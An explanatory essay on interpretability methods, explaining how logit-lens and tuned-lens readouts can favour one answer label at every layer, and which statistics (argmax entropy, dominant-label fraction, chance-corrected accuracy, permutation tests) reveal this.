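# Testing whether a layer-by-layer answer readout reflects the problem or only favours one label

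## How an answer is read from each layer, and how one label can win every time

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It processes the text through a few dozen stages, called layers, and normally people see only the answer from the last one. Since 2020, researchers have also decoded the layers in between. A layer-wise readout turns the internal state at each layer into scores over possible answers. People use these scores to argue about the layer at which a model's answer is settled, and about whether the model internally represented a correct answer that it never gave. These arguments can fail because, at some layers, the readout may score the same answer highest for nearly every problem. It is then right about as often as that answer is correct.

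### From hidden state to label

In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each input token has a vector of numbers at every layer, called its hidden state. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the total to a standard scale and multiplies it by the output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix). This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the position that matters is usually the last one in the prompt, just after a cue such as "Answer:".

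The logit lens performs those final two operations early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020, in a post about the model GPT-2 titled *interpreting GPT*. With W for the output matrix, h for the hidden state at some layer and LN for the model's own final normalisation, the formula is

scores at that layer = W · LN(h)

At the last layer, the logit lens reproduces the model's real output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that, at earlier layers, the true scores depend on the current hidden state plus all the updates that the remaining layers will add, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero.

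The results often look sensible. On GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw the decoded tokens move from nonsense or shallow guesses towards the final prediction, with a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle of the network. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. But the method is not guaranteed to work. *interpreting GPT* points out that a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, while the lens produced gibberish. According to the post, GPT-2 does not do this because additive updates make it easy to keep the same coordinates, and because a training penalty on large weights encourages many small changes over a few big ones.

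The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose and colleagues, transforms each layer's hidden state using a matrix and constant vector trained for that layer, then decodes the result with the logit lens. Training adjusts the matrix and vector to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to those of the model's final layer.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but perhaps only four matter in a study of multiple-choice questions. Researchers therefore often compare scores only within a label set, which contains the answers the readout can choose, such as A to D, yes and no, or the digits. The argmax label is the one with the highest score for one problem at one layer. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters classify news articles as real or fake by answering A or B, and decoded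 every layer with the logit lens. Over the full vocabulary, the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word, and accuracy stayed near zero until about layer 22 of 32. A readout restricted to A and B has to return one of the two letters at every layer, including layers where the state may not yet have any bearing on the question. If it has none, something other than the question determines which letter scores higher.

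### A fixed part and a varying part

What tips it is easiest to see with a little algebra. Take one layer and collect the normalised hidden states for all the problems in a test set. Let m be their average, and let r(x) be what remains for problem x once the average is gone. If w_k is the row of the output matrix that belongs to label k, then

score of label k on problem x = w_k · m + w_k · r(x)

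The first term, the label offset, is the same for every problem. The second term varies from problem to problem and averages to zero over the set, so it is the only part of the readout that can carry information about a particular problem.

The split is exact when each label is a single token, because the state has already been normalised and the remaining step is linear. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) therefore uses one-token labels for positive and negative, so that the layer's score equals the product of the normalised state and a fixed vector, up to rounding noise. This equality is only approximate for labels of several tokens.

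Only differences between labels matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities. A beats B on problem x whenever

(offset of A − offset of B) + (varying part of A − varying part of B) > 0

The first bracket is the same for every problem. If it exceeds the largest advantage the second bracket gives B on any problem, A always wins. With four labels, the same comparison applies to each pair. If the first bracket is somewhat smaller, A still wins on most problems, but B wins on the few where the second bracket favours it strongly.

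As an invented example, suppose A's offset is 3 higher than B's, and the varying part shifts the score difference by 1 in favour of the correct label. The difference A minus B is then 3 + 1 = 4 when A is correct and 3 − 1 = 2 when B is correct. Both are positive, so A always has the higher score, and on a test set with equally many A and B problems the readout is right half the time, the same as chance. Subtracting 3 from every difference gives +1 and −1, and the sign identifies the correct answer to every problem. The layer separates the two kinds of problem perfectly, but picking the label with the highest score discards that information.

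So a constant argmax label does not show whether the layer has the information. Setting the varying part to zero would make the difference 3 on every problem without changing any of the argmax labels.

The readout can also mislead about timing. In the example, suppose that some layers later the gap is still 3 but the varying part has grown from 1 to 4. The differences are now 7 for A problems and −1 for B problems, so the readout is correct on every problem. A plot of accuracy against depth would jump from 50% to 100% at the layer where the varying part overtook the gap. But the states already differed between A and B problems when the varying part was 1, so the jump need not mark the layer where the model decides. A shrinking gap with a constant varying part would produce the same jump.

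The offset depends on the test set as well as the layer. In a balanced set the average difference is 3. If nine problems in ten had the answer A, it would be 3.8, because the average would include some of the real signal. Subtracting 3.8 still sorts the problems correctly in this example, but the A problems come out at only +0.2, so a little noise would push many of them below zero.

### Where the offset comes from

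Token frequency is the best-documented source. In GPT-2 the final normalisation ends by adding a constant vector, and multiplying this vector by a token's row in the output matrix gives a number that depends only on the token. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the formula. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in the smallest GPT-2 these numbers track how common each word is in the training text, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When they removed the constant vector, the divergence between the model's average predictions and the corpus word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions it rose only to 0.17, so the constant vector matters much less there. The logit lens applies the same final normalisation at every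 layer, so it adds the same constants at layer 5 as at the last layer, even where the part that varies with the input may still be small.

Models without such a constant vector can carry a frequency preference in the output matrix itself. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) fitted a single direction whose scores approximately reproduce the token frequencies of a large text corpus, and found one in every family they examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia). They then split the final state into a component along this direction and a remainder, so that the scores become a frequency part plus a context part. This resembles the split into offset and variation, except that the weight on the frequency part changes with the input. The weight is high when the context provides little information and falls as informative text accumulates. Problems that share a template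 and a length would probably receive similar weights, in which case most of the frequency part would end up in the offset. The weight can also turn negative, as it did late in a passage in Llama-3.1-70B, which lowers the scores of common tokens. Liu and colleagues measured only the final layer, so how strong the component is in the middle of the network remains an open question.

A second source is a mismatch of coordinates between the middle layers and the last one. Belrose and colleagues observe that the logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero, though these need not average zero. If the later layers reliably add some constant amount, the model can come to depend on it, and a readout that omits it will be off in the same direction for every problem. The directions along which hidden states vary most also change with depth. To measure the net effect, Belrose and colleagues averaged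 the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages at the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, models from one family but of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. These figures make large offsets likely, but they cover the whole vocabulary on running text and don't measure how A would fare against B on an exam question.

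In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, through a small trained adapter. They applied the logit lens at the image-patch positions to compare the scores of two labels, "dog" and "cat". On photographs of cats, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on the cat's own patches until about layer 45 of 78. They also tried a Jacobian lens, which replaces each word's row in the output matrix with a gradient-based estimate of how a change in the hidden state at that layer would alter the word's final score. With this lens, they could distinguish dog patches from cat patches starting at the first layers. The logit lens makes it seem that the language model works out what the animal is halfway through, but the Jacobian lens indicates that the adapter has already delivered that information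 at the start.

Lee and colleagues attribute the early preference for "dog" to the language model's word priors. They also report that the adapter's output resembles real word vectors barely more than random vectors do, so the coordinates may also be the cause. The test does not distinguish between the two explanations. It used only six images of dogs and six of cats, and three smaller models from the Qwen3 family showed no comparable early signal.

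The third source is the format of the prompt. The instructions, option letters and closing "Answer:" are the same for every problem, so any preference they induce becomes part of the average. Singh and colleagues treat a lean towards the option letter A as well known. They randomised for each article whether A stood for "real" or "fake", so the lean remains but doesn't favour one verdict.

A mismatch of coordinates produces a readout artifact, a pattern caused by how the state is decoded. If the prompt makes the model lean towards A, that lean may be real and may persist to the last layer, where the model answers A too often. We learn little about the problem from the label in either case, but the lens causes the bias only in the first.

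### Two meanings of calibration

A readout that always gives A is badly calibrated in the sense that it favours one label regardless of the problem. "Calibrated" also has another established meaning, which can cause confusion. Belrose and colleagues use a related idea, calling a lens unbiased when the average probability it gives each token equals the average at the model's final layer. A lens that is unbiased in their sense can still be badly calibrated in the sense used here, because it will reproduce any preference for A that the model itself has.

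A system has good probability calibration if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Singh and colleagues compute it at each layer with ten bins. On original articles from one of their datasets, LLaMA-3-8B has an accuracy of 0.869 and a very low calibration error of 0.016 at the final layer.

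A readout can be well calibrated without being free of label bias, and vice versa. One that always picks A with 50% confidence has no calibration error on a balanced two-label test, but it is useless. In the worked example, before the subtraction, softmax gives A a probability of 98% on the A problems and 88% on the B problems, for a calibration error of about 0.45. After the subtraction, every answer is correct and neither label has an advantage, but each answer has only 73% confidence, so an error of 0.27 remains. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant would correct the confidence, but doing so to the original scores would have left A the winner on every problem.

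In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) warn that logit lens readouts "can be poorly calibrated, especially at early layers", because intermediate states aren't trained to be decoded by the output matrix. This could produce both kinds of failure, and they don't specify which they mean. They examine only the last ten layers and treat the results as an indication of what can be decoded, without making causal claims.

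### What depends on the answer

Claims about when a model decides are the most vulnerable to errors in the readout. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, argue from tuned lens readouts that a model answering multiple-choice questions first ranks the valid options highest, within roughly the first half of its layers, and chooses among them in the rest. They support the boundary between these phases with an experiment that swaps hidden states between tasks and does not rely on the lens. Many timing claims have no such support, and the choice of lens alone can change the layer at which an answer seems to emerge. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small model completes a phrase about the best of times with "worst", decoding what individual components write into the residual stream. The relevant components become legible only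 at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens.

The earlier date is not necessarily the right one. The tuned lens is trained to imitate the final output, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, cautions that this may make it hide intermediate steps and show something resembling the final prediction too soon.

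The other kind of claim is that a model has an answer internally that it does not output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the logit lens to models that count the letters in a word, and follows the scores through the layers to find where a wrong count overtakes the correct one. If that account is right, the model counts correctly but fails to output the count. But a fixed preference for one label could produce the same pattern. Suppose the readout at a middle layer is "2" for every word, 2 is the correct count for 30% of the words, and the model's final answer is wrong on a third of those. Then for one word in ten, the correct digit leads at the middle layer and a wrong one leads at the end, and each of these cases looks like a suppressed answer when examined on its own.

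Every such case shows the same thing, so looking at more of them would not help. The preference is visible only in the argmax labels for all the words together. Argmax entropy measures how evenly the wins are spread across the labels, the dominant-label fraction is the share of wins that go to the most common label, and ground-truth dominance is how often the correct label wins.

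## What the three statistics measure and what they can prove

Argmax entropy, dominant-label fraction and ground-truth dominance are not standard terms, so they need formulas. Take one layer, N problems and K labels. Let q(k) be the share of problems whose argmax label is k, and t(k) the share whose correct label is k. Then:

- argmax entropy: H = −Σ q(k) log₂ q(k)
- dominant-label fraction: D = the largest q(k)
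- ground-truth dominance: G = the share of problems whose argmax label is correct
- chance agreement: E = Σ q(k) · t(k)
- corrected score: (G − E) / (1 − E)

With logarithms to base 2, H is in bits. It is 0 when the same label wins on every problem and log₂ K when all K labels win equally often, which is 2 bits for four labels. H and D can be computed from the argmax labels alone, while the other three quantities also require the answer key.

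Researchers often report G under another name. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) applies the logit lens to four-option questions and defines layer-wise accuracy as the share of questions whose correct option ranks first. Researchers less often report counts of the winning labels, perhaps partly because of how logit lens results are usually presented. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual format as a heatmap over layers and token positions, where each cell shows the top token and one number (its probability, its rank or the entropy). A heatmap for one prompt can't show whether the top token is a prediction for that prompt or a token the layer favours on every prompt.

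Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer token after each written reasoning step, in order to find out when a model has internally settled on its answer. They ran five checks on the lens, including whether it matches the model's real output at the last layer and whether a second decoding method agrees with it, but they did not count how often each label won. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice science question, Llama 3.1 8B gives the correct option B a probability of at least 0.89 throughout, although its written calculation gives a value that matches none of the options. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model "knows" the answer. But a readout that favoured B on every question would show the same consistently high probability whenever B was correct.

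### One hundred problems and four labels

Suppose the argmax label at some layer is A on 94 of 100 problems, and B, C and D on two each. The statistic D is then 94/100 = 0.94. In H, the term for label A is 0.94 × 0.089 = 0.084 and the other three terms add up to 3 × 0.02 × 5.64 = 0.339, so H is about 0.42 bits out of a possible 2.

If each label is correct on 25 problems, E is 0.25. When the correct labels are balanced, E is always 1/K, whichever labels the readout gives. The readout's 94 A's can be right at most 25 times and its six other answers at most six times, so G can't exceed 0.31 and the corrected score can't exceed 0.08. In general, G is at most the sum over labels of the smaller of q(k) and t(k).

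If the same readout is tested on a set where A is correct on 70 problems and each other label on 10, E rises to 0.94 × 0.70 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.664. A G of 0.66 would then be far above the 25% people usually expect from four options, but answering A every time would get 70 problems right, and the corrected score is −0.01.

Suppose a second layer has counts of 31, 24, 23 and 22, with balanced correct labels and a G of 0.62. H is 1.99 bits, E is again 0.25, and the corrected score is (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.49. Only this layer's labels give any information about the individual problems, even though its raw accuracy is lower than the first layer's.

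### What a low entropy rules out

H also limits how much information the argmax label can carry about the correct label. Their mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. It equals H minus the uncertainty that remains about the argmax label once the correct label is known. That remainder can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most H. At the first layer, the argmax labels therefore carry at most 0.42 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four options.

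The true figure is usually well below the limit. In the best case for G, where all six departures from A are correct, the argmax labels carry only about 0.12 bits, because knowing that the correct answer is B doesn't determine whether the readout will give B or A.

A high H means the readout could carry information about the correct answer, but doesn't prove that it does. If the readout picked letters at random, H would be close to 2 bits and the information would be zero. G counts only exact matches, so it can miss information that is present. If a readout always named the letter after the correct one, perhaps because of an indexing error in the code that matches letters to tokens, G would be 0 even though the argmax label would identify the correct answer perfectly. A table of argmax labels against correct labels would show the error.

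These statistics describe the argmax labels, not the layer. In the two-label example from the previous section, the same label won every time, so H was 0, yet the scores separated the two kinds of problem without error. A measure that ignores constant offsets can detect this. For two labels, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen A problem has a higher A-minus-B score than a randomly chosen B problem. Adding 3 to every difference doesn't change the AUC, so it is 1 in that example, while accuracy is 50%. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, plots AUC by layer next to balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each correct label. A layer with a high AUC and a poor balanced accuracy probably has useful scores but a badly placed dividing line between the labels.

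D determines H almost completely when one label wins nearly always. Write h(D) for the entropy of a two-way split into D and 1 − D. If D is at least one half, then

h(D) ≤ H ≤ h(D) + (1 − D) · log₂(K − 1)

For a given D, H is lowest when one other label takes all the remaining wins and highest when the other labels share them equally. With four labels and D = 0.94, the limits are 0.33 and 0.42 bits, so reporting H alongside D adds little. At D = 0.5, they are 1 and 1.79 bits, and H is more useful because it distinguishes a readout that alternates between two labels from one that gives half the problems to A and spreads the rest. Both limits still hold when D is below one half, but H can't get as low as h(D), because a single other label with all the remaining wins would then be the dominant one. A tighter lower limit in this case is −log₂ D, which is 1.32 bits for D = 0.4, compared with 0.97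 for h(D).

### Agreement by chance

The corrected score is Cohen's kappa, with the readout and the answer key as the two raters. If the argmax labels and correct labels were unrelated, both would be k on a share q(k) · t(k) of the problems, and E is the sum of these shares over all labels. The score is the readout's gain over E divided by the largest possible gain. If the readout always gives A and A is always correct, E is 1 and the score is undefined, which is reasonable because we can't learn anything about the readout from such a test set.

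Kappa is often criticised for being too low when one category dominates. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they had three language models sort 300 reasoning traces into five categories. The models put 82% of their labels in one category, and each pair agreed on 77–82% of the traces. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.36, but another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.78. Li and colleagues treat AC1 as their main result because it is more stable under such imbalance. Both coefficients subtract chance agreement and rescale in the same way, so they differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Based on the published shares, chance agreement is about 0.68 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.08 for AC1, whose formula gives a smaller value the more one category dominates.

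AC1 may be a fair choice for judges, since most of the traces might really belong in one category. It doesn't suit a layer-wise readout, because the test is supposed to detect a dominant label, so the correction has to penalise one. In the example with counts of 94/2/2/2, correct labels of 70/10/10/10 and a G of 0.66, AC1 is 0.62. That looks like solid agreement, but the readout does worse than always giving the most common correct label.

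A low H is expected when the correct labels are concentrated on one option. If they were split 94/2/2/2, a perfect readout would have an H of 0.42 bits, a G of 1 and a corrected score of 1. So H should be compared with the entropy of the correct labels, not with log₂ K. On the 70/10/10/10 test set, that entropy is 1.36 bits, so a readout with an H of 0.42 bits is much too concentrated, but one at 1.4 bits would have about the right spread.

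The final layer provides a second comparison, because the logit lens reproduces the model's real output there. If the final layer also gives A on 94 problems, the preference at the earlier layer may be the model's own rather than a readout artifact. If the final counts are close to even, label counts can't show whether the lens introduces the preference or the model has it at the earlier layer and later layers cancel it.

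A readout's accuracy also depends on whether it is meant to identify the correct answer or the model's answer. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. At each layer, he averaged the hidden states of all training questions to which a model gave the same answer, then read a new question's state as the answer with the nearest average. At 90% of the network's depth, this identified the model's answer on 86–94% of test questions. When he built the averages from the true answers instead, the readout identified the true answer on only 61–75%. The models themselves were right on just 48–67% of the questions, so a readout that reliably matches a model's answers can still have a mediocre G.

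The table lists what each combination of H and G does not rule out. "High" and "low" are relative to the entropy of the correct labels, and neither has an established cut-off.

| Argmax entropy | Ground-truth dominance | What could produce it | What to compare next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Well above E | Scores that track the correct answer; wording that gives the answer away without any work by the model | A readout from the question text alone |
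| High | Near E | Noise; scores that track the model's own wrong answers or some other feature of the problem | The final layer's labels |
| High | Well below E | Labels swapped in a consistent way | A table of argmax labels against correct labels |
| Low | Near E | A label offset that hides useful scores; a label offset with nothing beneath it; the model's own preference | The final layer's label counts; AUC |
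| Low | Well above E | Correct labels that are themselves uneven; a few departures from the dominant label, most of them right | The entropy of the correct labels |

Even the first row, the hoped-for result, may have a simpler explanation. Rana replaced the hidden state with a vector built only from the spelling of the question, and this vector identified the model's answer 11–18% of the time. When he gave each question the answer to a different, randomly chosen question of the same kind, the figure was 6–8%. So part of the success above chance can come from spelling clues, such as a name that sounds Japanese, and subtracting E does not remove that part.

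### Entropy within a single problem

Several papers track "entropy" across layers but use the word for a different quantity. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) decode each layer with the logit lens and calculate the entropy of the resulting probabilities over the vocabulary, for one token at a time. They interpret a rise from one layer to the next as the model adding candidates for the next token, and a fall as the model discarding some. To support this, they counted the tokens that together make up the top 60% of the probability. In four models from the Llama and Gemma families, changes in that number had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy. A simple classifier could also tell from the pattern of entropy across layers alone whether a model was continuing a story, counting its words or extracting its main idea, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98.

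Ali and colleagues choose entropy partly because it stays the same if tokens swap places, which suits a vocabulary with no natural order. For the same reason, it can't reveal a fixed preference, since 97% on A has the same entropy as 97% on D. Consider three readouts of a balanced four-label test:

- The first gives A 97% on every problem and the other labels 1% each. The entropy within each problem is 0.24 bits, and the argmax entropy is 0.
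- The second gives 97% to whichever label is correct. The entropy within each problem is again 0.24 bits, but the argmax entropy is 2 bits.
- The third gives A 28% on every problem and the others 24% each. The entropy within each problem is almost 2 bits, and the argmax entropy is 0.

The first two readouts have the same entropy within each problem, and the third has higher entropy. Argmax labels don't distinguish the first readout from the third, because the top label is always A in both.

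The difference matters for one of Ali and colleagues' own experiments, in which models answered four-option questions from the MMLU benchmark while skipping the layers with the largest rises or falls in entropy. In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. A model could score at chance by choosing letters at random or by choosing C every time, which would be different kinds of damage. Counting how often the model chose each letter would show which had happened.

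*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect whether a model saw a maths problem during training, on the hypothesis that memorised answers take shape at earlier layers. For each problem and layer, it takes the probabilities of the ten digits, rescales them to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy and the largest probability. Both statistics measure how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which digit is ahead. If the lens favoured the digit 1 at an early layer, the model would therefore seem to settle on an answer early for every problem.

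He and colleagues report a difference between memorised and new problems, which a preference shared by all problems can't explain by itself. However, their classifier also receives the ten digit probabilities separately, and the memorised and new problems come from different benchmarks, so the classifier could pick up on differences in which digits are common as answers. Another of their experiments avoids this by using the same problems throughout. As they fine-tuned a model on these problems with more and more trainable parameters, the share that the detector flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%.

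Averaging one kind of entropy over a test set does not give the other kind. *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy* (2026) trains a classifier on each layer of a graph neural network, calculates the entropy of its prediction for every test node, divides by the maximum possible entropy and reports the average. In the three-readout example, this average would be 0.12 for both the first and the second readout. The paper also reports accuracy at each layer, which would distinguish these two readouts on a balanced test set.

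Average ranks can also hide a constant answer. *The Hard Decision Layer* groups the options by their rank at the final layer and averages each group's rank at earlier layers. Suppose an early layer ranks the options A, B, C, D in that order on every question, and the final answers are spread evenly over the four letters. The model's final choice then has an average rank of 2.5 at that layer, with a standard deviation of 1.12, exactly as it would if the layer ranked the options at random.

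Low entropy within a problem does not guarantee a correct answer either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports this for a different sort of readout. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned models to keep a secret word, then trained other language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about those models' hidden states. An oracle trained on the states of the model hiding "leaf" became worse at naming "leaf". When the model was giving hints about its word, a general-purpose oracle gave its top guess a probability of 0.80 and the correct word 0.63. The specialised oracle gave its top guess 0.86 and the correct word only 0.28, while its entropy fell from 0.53 to 0.43 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Bersia and Gaintseva therefore compare the probability of the correct word with that of the top guess. Like G, this comparison requires knowing the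 correct answer.

They also measured a floor instead of calculating one, by giving the oracles hidden states from unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?". They reasoned that success there would reflect a prior bias rather than a reading of the state. This is a sensible control, but the floor may be too high. Their classifiers could identify the secret word from such states almost perfectly, so the fine-tuning probably leaves a trace of the word even when the model is doing arithmetic.

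### How much a hundred problems can settle

All these quantities are estimates from a sample. Entropy calculated from observed shares is on average too low, because a finite sample tends to look more uneven than its source. The shortfall is roughly (K − 1) / (2N · ln 2) bits as long as every label turns up several times. With four labels, that is 0.02 bits for 100 problems and 0.11 for 20. D is on average too high. If four labels were equally likely to win, the most frequent one would still win about 30 times in 100, so the counts of 31, 24, 23 and 22 give no reason to suspect a preference. With 20 problems, it would win about seven times, so a D of 0.35 would not be evidence of a preference either.

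Mutual information estimated directly from the table of argmax and correct labels comes out too high. For four labels and 100 problems, the excess is about 0.065 bits even when the two are unrelated.

A permutation test checks whether G is above chance. It shuffles the correct labels among the problems, recalculates G, and repeats this a few thousand times. Shuffling preserves both sets of frequencies, so the average of the shuffled values is E. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose G equals or exceeds the observed G. For the second layer in the example, the shuffled values have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the observed G of 0.62 is more than eight standard deviations above chance. A readout that always gives A has the same G in every shuffle, so its p-value is 1.

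A readout can have a small p-value and still be wrong on most problems. In the first-layer example, the labels are balanced and all six departures from A are correct. A shuffle would do that well about 1 time in 4,000, so the association is almost certainly real, but the readout is right on only 31 of 100 problems. The result is still useful because it suggests that the layer contains information that the offset mostly hides.

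Researchers can estimate an interval with the bootstrap. They draw N problems from the test set with replacement, recalculate the statistics, repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the results. For the second layer, this would give roughly 0.52 to 0.72 for G and 0.37 to 0.62 for the corrected score. The method fails if one label wins every time, because every resample then has an H of exactly 0. Even if one label wins on all 100 problems, other labels could still win on up to 3% of problems in the long run, and H could then be as high as 0.24 bits.

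Both methods assume that the problems are independent. Rana's test set includes several questions about the same person or town, with up to three wordings of each, and he calls the questions about one subject near copies of each other. He therefore put all the questions about a subject in the same half, training or test. A bootstrap on data like this should also resample whole subjects, or the intervals will be too narrow.

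### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

Testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances to get a high G by luck. If all 32 readouts were random and independent, the highest G on a balanced test of 100 problems would average about 0.34, and a permutation test on that layer alone would often give a significant result. Real layers are not independent, because each one adds an update to the same residual stream, so the highest G expected by chance is probably lower. The dependence also means that good results in ten neighbouring layers may come from a single lucky result.

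The permutation test can account for the search across layers. For each shuffle, the test calculates G at every layer with the same shuffled labels and keeps only the highest value. The observed maximum must then be high relative to the distribution of these shuffled maxima. If some layers have uneven label counts, it is better to maximise G − E than G, because layers with different counts have different chance levels.

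Another option is to choose the layer on separate data. Rana defined the layer at which an answer becomes readable as the first one where the readout's accuracy gets halfway from chance to its peak, and he located it using only the training questions. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 15. On the test questions, the share of correct readings rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. This jump can't come from picking a layer that happened to score well on the test questions, because Rana didn't use them to choose it.

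How much the choice of layer matters depends on what is being read. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reads from hidden states whether a question is answerable and whether the model's answer is correct, and uses a nested procedure to keep layer selection separate from evaluation. For answerability, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 at all three depths tested in all five models, so almost any layer would do. For correctness, the AUC rose with depth from 0.64 to 0.74 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.79 to 0.88 in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 in Qwen2.5-3B, so a "best layer" in that model would reflect little more than noise.

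Selection can also be informal. Gurgurov and colleagues chose the last ten layers because the decoded word fragments were legible there in the examples they looked at. This is a reasonable precaution against a poor lens. But if layers are chosen because their output looks right, the selected layers will look better than the model as a whole.

### Many labels, or no fixed list

The same value of D indicates a stronger preference for one label when there are more labels. With 62 labels, a D of 0.2 means the readout gives one answer about twelve times as often as an even split would predict. Dividing H by the entropy of the correct labels makes tests with different label sets easier to compare. The test set also has to be large enough. H cannot exceed log₂ N, so on 50 problems it stays below 5.65 bits even if every problem gets a different label. For 62 labels and 100 problems, the formula for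 the shortfall gives 0.44 bits, but the formula is unreliable at that size because most labels appear once or not at all.

Answers often fall into kinds, so chance agreement should be calculated within each kind. Rana's 62 answers consist of 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. A readout that recognised only that a question asks for a country, and then guessed, would be right 1 time in 24. If chance were calculated from all the answers pooled together, it would be 1 in 62, and this readout would score well above it without any information about which country is correct. Rana therefore lets the readout choose only among answers of the right kind, and his shuffled control swaps answers only within a kind.

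A layer-wise readout usually scores only the first token of an answer, which causes a related problem when answers have several tokens. In He and colleagues' setting, the first token is the first digit of a number, so 12 and 150 count as the same label, and 0 is rarely correct. E therefore has to be calculated from the actual frequencies of first digits instead of assuming 1/10.

Without a fixed list, the readout chooses from the whole vocabulary, and H becomes hard to interpret. It may be low because one common word wins on most problems, or high because a different irrelevant word wins on each. Singh and colleagues found that their middle layers often produced ordinary words instead of A or B. They calculated their calibration results both over the full vocabulary and over the two letters alone, and the two versions differed by at most about 0.05 on all the large effects. The direction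 of one small effect was not robust, and they base no claim on it. The choice between the full vocabulary and the two letters matters more in the middle layers. Forcing a choice between A and B hides the ordinary words, while dropping the problems where an ordinary word wins leaves a sample that the readout itself has selected. It is safer to count "none of the labels" as an additional label. A layer where it wins on 90% of problems then has a D of 0.9, and readers can see that the layer was not yet choosing between the answers.

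## What label counts in real readouts show

Four studies that track a model's answers across its layers report accuracies or average ranks instead of label counts, so readers can usually compute G but not H or D.

| Study | Models and task | Label set | Readout, at every layer | H and D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters; real or fake news | Full vocabulary, or A and B | Logit lens | No | Yes |
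| Gupta and colleagues | GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B; exam questions, sentiment and two other tasks | A to D, positive and negative, and others | Tuned lens | At best a rough D for sentiment | No |
| *The Hard Decision Layer* | Four models of 2–8 billion parameters; four sets of multiple-choice questions | A to D; also 1 to 4 and i to iv | Logit lens | No | Yes |
| Rana | Four models of 1–9 billion parameters; factual questions | 62 answers of four kinds | Nearest average state | No | Yes, mostly against the model's own answer |

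### What a restricted label set hides

In the middle layers, where ordinary words often score highest, the full-vocabulary readout of Singh and colleagues has an accuracy near zero. A readout restricted to A and B always outputs one of them, even if both score far below some irrelevant word. Since the correct letter is random for each article, this restricted readout would be right about half the time on states that contain no information about the verdict. The same hidden states can therefore give an accuracy near 0% or near 50%, depending on which tokens the readout compares.

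The near-zero accuracy also gives a rough label count. If A or B scored highest on 4% of articles and the state carried no information about the verdict, accuracy would be about 2%. So an ordinary word must score highest on almost every article, and D is close to 1 if we pool these words as "none of the labels". We still don't know which letter scored higher, because the published comparison of the two label sets covers only the final layer.

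This makes the rise at about layer 22 of 32 hard to interpret. Full-vocabulary accuracy counts an article as correct only when the correct letter scores higher than both the ordinary words and the wrong letter. Before the rise, the correct letter could already have scored higher than the wrong one for ten layers, or A could have scored higher than the other letter on every article. To distinguish these cases, we would need the restricted accuracy at each layer and the share of articles on which either letter is the top-scoring token in the whole vocabulary.

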